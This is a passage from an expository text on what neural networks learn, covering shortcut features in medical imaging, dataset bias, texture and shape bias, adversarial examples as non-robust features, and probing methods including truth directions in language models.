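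To use this shortcut, a network must recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and it identified the correct hospital for 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. But the network did not need the token, because an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

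This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia detectors used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues drew five new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 per cent of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Score at these hospitals | Score in Indiana |
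|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the detectors did on new patients from the same hospitals and the worse they tended to do in Indiana. When the diagnosis was equally common at each hospital, the two scores were almost the same. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the first table, because only the division of cases changed.

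The comparison with Indiana has weaknesses. Only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, so the score of 0.815 has a wide plausible range, from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at one hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital. The hospitals also labelled their images differently. At Mount Sinai, a text-reading program counted an image as pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report listed it as a possibility, so part of the difference in pneumonia rates may come from the labels rather than the patients. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest score of the three in Indiana, so pooling the data may well have helped it, but 0.931 was not a good estimate of how it would perform there.

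The problem remains even when a network is trained and tested at a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent).

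Some shortcuts would pass even a test at a new hospital. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, because that is the treatment. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well wherever doctors use this treatment, but it would miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

### Which collection did this picture come from?

Hospitals use different machines, so their images differ, perhaps unsurprisingly. Researchers have tried to make large collections of internet pictures as varied as possible, partly to avoid such differences. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) tested whether a network could still tell such collections apart. They revived a game that Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed in 2011, in which each image's label is the name of the collection it came from.

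Researchers trained a network to identify which of three collections an image came from, using a million training images from each. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, while CC and DataComp contain captioned images from the wider web. The network was right for 84.7 per cent of held-out images, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Accuracy exceeded 62 per cent for every possible set of three from six collections. A tiny network with 7,000 weights reached 72.4 per cent on the first three. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could look through the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 per cent.

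Liu and He then asked whether their networks had only memorised which image belonged where. To test this, they divided images from a single collection, YFCC, into three arbitrary sets, so that a network could learn only the assignment of each image. With 1,000 images per set, a network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images but about 33 per cent on held-out images. Training failed with 100,000 images per set. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had memorised many more images, so this limit depends on the network and its settings.

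With the real collections, by contrast, held-out accuracy rose from 72.4 to 80.1 and then 84.7 per cent as the number of training images per collection grew from 10,000 to 100,000 and then a million. Altering the images during training, which makes them harder to memorise, also generally raised held-out accuracy. Both results indicate that the networks had found patterns that many images share.

These patterns cannot be mainly invisible traces of file compression. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise, changed the colours and reduced the resolution in both training and testing, and accuracy was still 78.1 per cent after heavy blurring and 68.4 per cent at 32 by 32 pixels. The human players mentioned clues such as white backgrounds in DataComp and people and scenery in YFCC, but Liu and He say that what the networks picked up remains largely unclear.

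The differences between collections are real patterns, and a network trained on ordinary photographs can use them as a shortcut similar to the hospital one. If one collection supplied most of the cats and another most of the dogs, a network could predict the animal partly from the style of the picture, and testing it on held-out images from the same two collections would not reveal this.

### Texture and shape

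For several years, the most widely cited claim about what image networks learn was that they go by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, based it on pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for images.) They showed 1,280 such pictures to people and to networks, and counted the answers that matched either cue:

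shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent for the three other networks.

ResNet-50's design does not force it to rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. After training on these pictures, the same network had a shape bias of 81 per cent. Overall shape is much less necessary for predicting labels in ordinary ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain most outlines, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary images, but for only 10 per cent of the repainted ones.

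Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the pictures in which shape and texture conflict. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline, and it took up more of the image because it filled the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also gives examples in which outlines leaked into the texture. The bias formula leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture, so a network that matched the shape in 10 pictures and the texture in 10 would have the same bias as one that matched each in 500.

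Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the original images.

| Viewer | Shape disrupted, 3 × 3 grid | Shape disrupted, 6 × 6 grid | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
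|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence. But they measured that smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the gap between 79.5 and 27.6 per cent may come from this difference in strength. They also acknowledge that no treatment removes a cue completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges. Comparisons within a column are safer because every person and model saw the same altered images, and they show a clear difference between the older ResNet-50 and both people and CLIP.

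Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other types of image. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, perhaps because a field or a housing estate has a characteristic texture but no fixed outline. These results make a general preference for texture doubtful, as does Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks relied more on shape than texture in their artificial images. Which feature a network uses varies with the images, the labels and the training method.

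### Features shaped by the inputs

A network can learn something useful from images even when their labels are random, so labels and shortcuts don't determine everything it learns. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* tested this by training networks on CIFAR10 images with random labels and then training them further on different CIFAR10 images. The first stage sometimes helped with the second and sometimes hurt, depending on the settings.

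The paper proves that the main directions of variation in the weights come to line up with those in the data. A simplified calculation suggests why, using one unit that adds up its weighted inputs, each of which averages zero. In the first training step, each example changes the weights by (p − y) times its inputs, and with random labels p − y is +0.5 or −0.5 at random. These changes partly cancel, but along a direction in which the inputs have standard deviation s, n examples leave a typical total of 0.5 × s × √n. With 10,000 examples, this is 150 where s is 3 and 50 where s is 1. The weights therefore move furthest in the directions in which the images vary most, even though the labels are random.

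Features of this kind reflect the inputs rather than the category, but they may still help identify a category whose members differ from other things in one of those directions.

Liu and He found something similar with labels that were arbitrary but not random. A network trained only to name the collection each picture came from had learned features that help to recognise what the picture shows. They froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classifier's accuracy was 27.7 per cent when the network had learned to name three collections and 34.8 per cent when it had learned to name six, compared with 6.7 per cent when the network's weights were random. Two methods designed to learn features without labels did far better, at 68.0 and 76.7 per cent.

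### Retraining the last layer

A network can also compute the intended feature but give it too little weight. Like the assayer's program, the last layer of a classifier multiplies each feature from the layer before by a weight and adds up the results. If those features include both the light and the roundness of the grain, new weights in the last layer are enough to correct the mistake.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced this repair. Researchers train the whole network as usual, then freeze every layer except the last and fit a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The assayer could photograph a new tray with each mineral in both kinds of light. The light would then no longer predict which mineral was gold, so refitting would shrink its weight towards zero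 and increase the weight on roundness, and the program would recognise gold in the afternoon.

A logistic regression on a modest number of new examples cannot build a complicated visual feature from scratch, so when the repair works, the original network must already have been computing one. Its wrong answers were a poor guide to what it had learned. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) states that the repair succeeds only if the network learned both the intended feature and the shortcut during ordinary training, but relied too heavily on the shortcut in its last layer.

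Experiments in the same paper indicate that using held-out examples helps mainly because they are better balanced between groups, such as gold in morning light and gold in afternoon light. The experiments did not support the initial hypothesis, which was that held-out images escape an effect called neural collapse. In neural collapse, the features of all the training images in a class tend to become nearly identical late in training. If held-out images escaped this, logistic regression on them could find a rule that ignores the shortcut.

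Collapse may limit the repair, because the features just before the last layer can lose distinctions that earlier layers preserve. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* finds that features from earlier layers are often far more useful on data from a new source. Classifiers built on these earlier features without any training on the new source often did about as well as a last layer retrained on it. A failed repair therefore doesn't show that the network never computed the intended feature, since an earlier layer may have it.

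In other cases the feature may not exist in any layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls it a "tenuous" assumption that networks learn both features and merely weight them badly in the last layer. The assumption is easy to doubt for exclusive or, the rule the paper studies. If the layer before the last only passes on the positions of two switches, no final weights can predict the lamp, because a weighted sum of the two positions cannot represent exclusive or.

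Hermann and Lampinen's experiments show both situations. In their pictures, probes could often still read features that the network did not need for its answer, though less well than before training. In their strings of bits, probes could recover the difficult feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more flexible nonlinear probes did little better. Probes could still read the feature's individual bits with about 80 per cent accuracy. The network had kept information about the bits but had not combined it, so a new last layer could have recovered almost nothing of the difficult feature.

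## Predictive features that people do not recognise

Networks also use features that people can't see but that keep working on new images. The light in the assayer's photographs, by contrast, is visible once someone points it out, and it stops predicting the mineral in the next laboratory. Researchers came across the features people can't see through *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a network misread them. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recalls the most famous one, a photograph of a panda. After an alteration too small for people to notice, a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

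One early explanation was that such networks had fitted noise in their training samples. If so, whatever the alteration changes should be useless for classifying new images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) devised a test of this prediction in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

### Training on labels that all look wrong

Suppose each of the assayer's photographs has a roundness score (1 for gold, −1 for pyrite) and 800 pixel values. Every pixel is 0.05 above average for gold and 0.05 below average for pyrite, too little for her to see. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its input, so if roundness ends up with a weight of 1, each pixel has a weight of 0.05. For a gold grain, z = 1 + 800 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 3.

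Someone who knows the weights now lowers all 801 input numbers by 0.1. Roundness only falls to 0.9, but every pixel goes from 0.05 to −0.05. The new total is z = 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the program outputs "pyrite", although the grain looks as round as before.

Ilyas and colleagues define the two kinds of feature by how well they track the label, before and after the worst alteration an attacker could make. Write the label y as +1 or −1, and scale each feature f to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is *useful* if

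E[y × f(x)] > 0

and *robustly useful* if

E[min over allowed alterations δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

With alterations of up to 0.1, roundness scores 1 on the first test and 0.9 on the second. The total of the 800 pixels scores 1 on the first and −1 on the second, so it is a useful but *non-robust* feature.

Ilyas and colleagues began with an ordinary trained network. They assigned each training image a target class, altered the image slightly until the network put it in that class, and replaced its label with the target. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone, then tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. They chose the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, for example relabelling all dogs as cats and all cats as birds. The results below are held-out accuracies in per cent.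 Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

| Training images | CIFAR10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, true labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR10. The fixed version is more surprising because the features people can see in those images consistently point to the wrong answer. A network that had learned only those features would call an ordinary dog a cat, and would score close to zero.

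The assayer's example shows how a network can do better. Under the fixed rule, the round grains in her new training set are labelled "pyrite" and have a roundness of 0.9 and pixels at −0.05. The angular grains are labelled "gold" and have a roundness of −0.9 and pixels at 0.05. Gradient descent gives roundness a weight of −0.9 for every 0.05 it gives each pixel. For an ordinary gold grain, roundness contributes −0.9 to z and the pixels contribute 2, so z = 1.1 and the program classifies the grain as gold. It classifies every ordinary grain correctly, even though all its training labels looked wrong.

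Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a direct result of networks' sensitivity to features that generalise well. Training reinforces any feature that helps predict the label, with no preference for those people recognise, such as a tail or a pair of ears. On this view, adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, since people decided which changes to an image should not matter. It also follows that an explanation of such a network cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the network computes.

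The theory also accounts for the fact that alterations made to fool one network often fool others, which noise could not easily explain. Networks that learned from the same population may well rely on the same faint features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by such alterations when trained normally.

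### What the critics found

The journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an alteration can also carry a trace of the visible features. In the assayer's example with random targets, half of the grains relabelled "gold" were already gold, and the alteration raises their roundness to 1.1. The other half were pyrite, whose roundness rises from −1 to −0.9. The average roundness of grains labelled "gold" is therefore 0.1 instead of 0, and a program could learn to use roundness from this weak link. Goh estimated that such leaks could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy.

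Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the fixed version partly to deal with this problem. In that version, a small alteration cannot stop roundness from pointing to the wrong mineral, so any leak works against the result. The 43.7 per cent is therefore better evidence for invisible features than the higher 63.3 per cent.

Goh also described a feature that meets the formal definition of non-robust but that nobody needs. It mixes a useful visible feature with a useless fragile one. The fixed version is evidence against this explanation too, because an alteration would flip only the useless part, and the new network would learn to connect the visible part with the wrong class.

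Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still gave the right answer. These images fooled the chosen network about 99 per cent of the time, but fooled a freshly trained one only 0.8 or 1.7 per cent of the time, depending on which of two ways he used to limit the size of the alterations. Images made with the standard method fooled a freshly trained network 52.1 or 82.5 per cent of the time.

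He then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on his altered images got only 2.5 or 2.8 per cent of ordinary images right, compared with 23.7 or 33.2 per cent for the standard method. It had learned the visible features together with their wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accept this result. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the bugs from networks would not eliminate them all. Nakkiran's figures for the standard method also show that the two kinds of feature can have similar influence. Under one limit, the new network followed the visible features on 40.4 per cent of ordinary images and gave the true class on 23.7 per cent. Under the other, the figures were 27.3 and 33.2 per cent.

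Nakkiran also produced the vulnerability without any useful invisible feature. His images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one in ten was mislabelled. A simple rule can classify them even if every pixel is shifted by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But after a network trained on 10,000 of them until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, a shift of 0.01 changed its answer for nearly all test images. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

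Eric Wallace suggested in another comment that the second network might just be copying the first, since all its labels came from the first network's mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues agree that it copies features, but argue that copying helps on ordinary images only if those features predict the true labels. They give the example of a network that labels an image "frog" whenever the background is green. A second network trained on its mistakes will also associate green with frogs, and will classify some real frogs correctly.

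This answers Wallace, but the example also shows a limit of the experiment. A green background predicts the frog label because of how people photographed frogs for that collection, not because it is part of what makes something a frog. The CIFAR10 test images come from the same source as the training images, so the background can predict their labels too. Ilyas and colleagues ruled out noise as the only explanation, but a feature that people don't recognise could still be a shortcut.

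### Features that suit one kind of training

If an invisible feature belongs to the category, we might expect networks trained in other ways to benefit from it too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built each test image by adjusting a random image until a network's internal activity matched its activity for a real image. Images made with an ordinary network looked like noise to people but contained the features the network used. Images made with a network trained to resist attacks looked more like the real images.

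Li and colleagues trained new networks on each set in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, a network learned to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images. For CIFAR10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. In the original work, which judged them by supervised training alone, the two had scored 0.854 and 0.823.

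The reverse test used non-robust features from a network that had learned to match copies of images, and gave a similar result. A new network of that kind reached 60.0 per cent accuracy using these features, but a network trained with labels reached only 18.7 per cent. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts specific to one kind of training, and deny that they are "real".

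That depends on their definition, under which a feature is truly useful only if it works under every kind of training. The assayer's 800 pixels could fail this test. A difference of 0.05 hardly helps a network fill in a missing patch, and training without labels is unlikely to pick it out. Yet the pixels predict the mineral on every new tray from the same source, so they meet the definition of a real pattern. Li and colleagues' result also does not directly explain the 43.7 per cent, because they tested images matched to a network's activity, not the relabelled images.

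This finding is more relevant to natural kinds. If a feature reflected whatever holds a category together, it should be connected with many other properties of the thing in the picture, and so be useful for reconstructing the picture. A feature that helps only to predict the label is less likely to reflect what holds the category together.

Li and colleagues also weakened a companion claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary training on images stripped of non-robust features produces a robust network. In a later test, a network trained this way classified 81.8 per cent of ordinary CIFAR10 images correctly, but only 12.4 per cent under a stronger attack than the original work had used. Features that look sensible to people are apparently not enough to make a network robust.

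### Signal, noise or lens flare

People first took the invisible features for noise, and the relabelling experiment then seemed to suggest that they were facts about the categories. Buckner proposes a third option, that they may be *artefacts*, which are predictive but owe their form to the method of recording or processing. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light is and how strong it is, but its shape depends on the lens, and nobody in the room would have seen it.

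One of Buckner's examples comes from his own life. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a visual migraine, which he never had anywhere else. The jagged shape in his vision was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

A mathematical example is closer to what networks do. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up sine waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. Engineers can use the overshoot to locate the jump accurately, but it gives a misleading estimate of how high the signal goes.

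People's inability to see a feature is poor evidence that it is an artefact. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks dull to us may have strong contrasts for them. A biologist who dismissed those contrasts could not explain why the birds choose the mates they do. People may also partly perceive the features that networks use. Buckner cites experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at apparently meaningless images that networks had classified with confidence, and guessed the networks' labels more often than expected by chance.

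Predictive features that people do not recognise raise Goodman's puzzle about green and grue again. As Buckner observes, Quine's appeal to evolution gives us a reason to rely on our own sense of similarity, but it doesn't show that other ways of judging similarity would work less well.

Whether something is an artefact also depends on what we want to know. A fan counted 721 lens flares in J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film, and Abrams wanted them there. We can learn something about the film from them, but a viewer who mistook one for a phaser beam would misunderstand the scene.

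Buckner suggests investigating a particular feature by finding out which design choices produce it. Image generators used to produce pictures with faint checkerboard patterns, until researchers traced the patterns to the step size of one operation and replaced that operation. Buckner also suggests trying several different methods on the same data, because a feature that appears under all of them is less likely to come from any one. So far, the results for non-robust features are mixed. They reappear when researchers change the architecture, but mostly not when they change the kind of training. Buckner warns that nobody can be sure whether to vary the architecture or the training without knowing where the features come from.

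The third is intervention. Medicine that stopped Buckner's migraine would not have changed the forest. But if chemists could make a protein fold differently by changing a pattern that a network had found in it, the pattern would be unlikely to be an artefact. Buckner concedes that this may be too much to demand. It clearly is for medical signs, since a rash is a real sign of measles even though covering it with make-up does not cure the disease.

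Reversing the intervention doesn't help much to distinguish the rash from the lens flare either, because the rash goes away when the patient recovers and the flare goes away when someone turns off the lamp. Changing the instrument works better, because the flare changes with the lens, while the rash appears in any camera and a doctor can see it without one.

### Doing a concept's work without the concept

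A network can track a category by a feature people cannot see and still lack much of what people have when they understand the category. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) calls what the network has instead a *functional concept proxy*. This is something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in some set, but not in at least one task outside it. The assayer's 800 pixels play the role of the concept "gold" for ordinary photographs, but not once someone alters the photographs.

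As evidence that networks develop such proxies by themselves, Boge cites work by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures. Some of its units were active where the pictures contained trees, though nobody had trained it specifically to draw trees. As the researchers switched off more of these units, the trees gradually disappeared.

Other units in the generator produced greyish-violet smudges, which Boge takes as a reason not to say that the network has concepts. A person's concept of a bed is connected with concepts such as sleep and furniture, and new experience can add to or revise these connections. In a network that generates images of bedrooms, the patterns for beds may be tied to meaningless smudges. Boge thinks learned correlations between pixels explain this behaviour as well as concepts would. His own term, "proxy", is very permissive. He would presumably say that an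 automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for "person", but that its engineers put it there. He considers networks special because they can develop proxies nobody designed.

Neural networks may develop features for which people have no concept. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' body language, and researchers use his name for networks that succeed by shortcuts. Boge's *Actually Smart Hans Problem* is the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it has found features that generalise well but that no scientist has a concept for. Scientists then have good predictions but don't understand why they work.

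Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, describe an experiment that shows how to identify such a feature and why doing so can be difficult. Physicists look for a new particle partly by calculating a quantity called invariant mass for each collision, because the particle appears as a bump in the distribution of these masses. Chang and colleagues had a network that could pick out simulated collisions involving a new particle, although they had not given it this quantity. When they reweighted the data to flatten the mass distribution, the network began to fail badly, so it had evidently been relying on mass or something equivalent.

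The researchers could flatten the distribution of masses only because they already knew about mass. Boge and de Regt doubt that anyone without the concept of mass would have noticed what was missing from the data. If a feature is new to science, researchers first have to guess what it might be.

### Sex in the retina and race in X-rays

Two well-known examples come from medicine. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict people's sex from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. Doctors had not known that either could be predicted from such images.

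Accurate predictions for new patients show that the images and labels are related, but not why. The retina itself could differ between men and women, perhaps in its blood vessels, or the photographs could differ for some other reason, such as pupil width or how the person sat at the camera. Photographing the same people with a second type of camera would help to distinguish these explanations. So would comparing men and women who match on the suspected quantity, much as Chang and colleagues flattened the distribution of masses. If accuracy falls sharply when the groups match on pupil width, the network had been using pupil width or something closely tied to it.

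Researchers can use a feature that people do not recognise as a biological marker only if they can describe it well enough for others to measure it without the network. The measurement then has to predict the label in patients whose images were not used to find the feature. Inspecting a network can suggest many candidates, and one may pass this test by luck, so researchers would need to repeat it on another group of patients, preferably imaged with different equipment.

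Lotter (2024) found that the technical settings used to take and process chest X-rays influence a network's predictions of race, which suggests that part of the cue comes from the equipment. This resembles the hospital-specific cues that the pneumonia detectors used. The settings may not account for all of the accuracy, because a network can use several features at once, and some of the others may be anatomical.

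Self-reported race is also partly a social category, so even a purely anatomical cue would not make race a natural kind, for the same reasons that accurate classifiers do not establish that there are two kinds of brain. A technical cue could also be useful to some people. Suppose a hospital used portable machines more often for patients of one race, and a network used the resulting differences in the images to predict race. An anatomist would call the feature an artefact, but it would be relevant to someone investigating how the hospital treats its patients.

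## How to test what a feature represents

Suppose researchers suspect that a network uses pupil width to predict sex from photographs of the retina. They can measure the pupils in a set of photographs, record the network's internal activity for each photograph, and train a probe to tell wide pupils from narrow ones using that activity alone. If the probe does well on new photographs, the activity contains information about pupil width.

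But a probe is itself a supervised learner, so its results raise the same doubts as the network's. A flexible probe may itself compute the pupil width from details of the photograph that the network merely passes on. A simple probe may fail because the network stores the width in a form that the probe can't extract, just as no weighted sum of two switch positions can compute their exclusive or.

### Control tasks

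Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from the probe. They studied ELMo, an early language network that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from those numbers. They then trained the same probes on a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Gold" might always count as a verb, for example. ELMo could not have learned these tags from English, so the probe has to memorise them. The comparison gives a measure called *selectivity*:

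selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe has to label 100 words as nouns or verbs. Ninety are always nouns or always verbs, and ten are words like "plant", which are nouns half the time. A probe that memorises one answer per word gets the ninety right and five of the ten, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. On the control task, where a word's tag never depends on the sentence, it scores 100 per cent, so its selectivity is 95 minus 100, or −5. Another probe can't memorise words but can read the network's own distinction between nouns and verbs. It might score 98 per cent on the real task and 50 per cent on the control, for a selectivity of 48. Only the second probe's accuracy is good evidence about the network, though the two probes score almost the same on the real task.

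Hewitt and Liang's real task had 45 tags. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Probe | Source of the activity | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
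| Linear | untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control, so it mostly helped the probe memorize. The last two rows show that accuracy alone can also understate what a network has learned. A probe on ELMo's second layer was barely more accurate at predicting parts of speech than one on an untrained network, but it probably relied more on something ELMo had learned, because individual words were harder to identify from the second layer.

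*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, which contradicted the paper's other tests. Control tags depend only on the identity of the word, and a network's activity usually contains that information. Low selectivity can therefore result from the network preserving word identity well, as well as from the probe being good at memorising.

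A highly selective probe can still detect something that only correlates with the intended property. Random tags break the link with the property and also with everything that correlates with it, so a probe that was meant to detect gold but actually detected morning light would be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless takes high selectivity to indicate that the network genuinely encodes the property.

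A control can rule out a particular correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether internal states taken from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would recover an answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

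### A direction for truth

Much recent research on probes is about whether language models have a feature for truth. These models sometimes contradict answers they give elsewhere, and a probe that detects truth from their internal activity might expose these contradictions.

A feature that separates true statements from false ones can help a model predict ordinary text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones, so separating the two helped to predict what came next. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned such a feature.

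To train a truth probe, researchers feed a model statements that they have labelled true or false and record its activity at the end of each one. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) did this with Meta's LLaMA 30B model in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probes trained on other topics correctly classified 82.6 per cent of statements about scientific facts, but only 40.8 per cent of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original statements about scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on these negated statements to only 52.6 per cent.

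A probe that detected truth should not do worse than guessing on sentences that contain "not". Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that their probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences. That feature could have been whether the main words belong together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do in both "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found better evidence for a truth feature. They used simple statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger, together with versions that had the opposite truth values. Their simplest probe uses the direction

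θ = average activity for true statements − average activity for false statements

Suppose a model has one feature for truth and another for close association between words. In plain statements about cities, both features point towards "true" when the statement is true, but in negated statements the association feature points the wrong way. Training on both sets makes the association feature useless, so the probe relies on the truth feature. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements and their opposites improved accuracy on other sets. In LLaMA-2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish statements correctly.

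True sentences also tend to be likely, so a probe trained to detect truth might be detecting likelihood instead. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claims, labelled by whether its last word was the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. On some sets where true statements were less likely than false ones, these probes did worse than guessing at telling them apart, so the truth probes had found something beyond likelihood.

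Next they changed the feature. They gave a model a false statement about a Spanish word, added θ to its activity at the end of the statement, and let it go on to label the statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", then

effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. A second test subtracted θ from true statements and measured the reverse effect.

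| Source and type of direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row is impressive because a direction found in sentences about cities changed answers about Spanish words. The second row comes from probes that were about as accurate but usually had less effect, so the direction that best reads a feature may not be the one to use for changing it.

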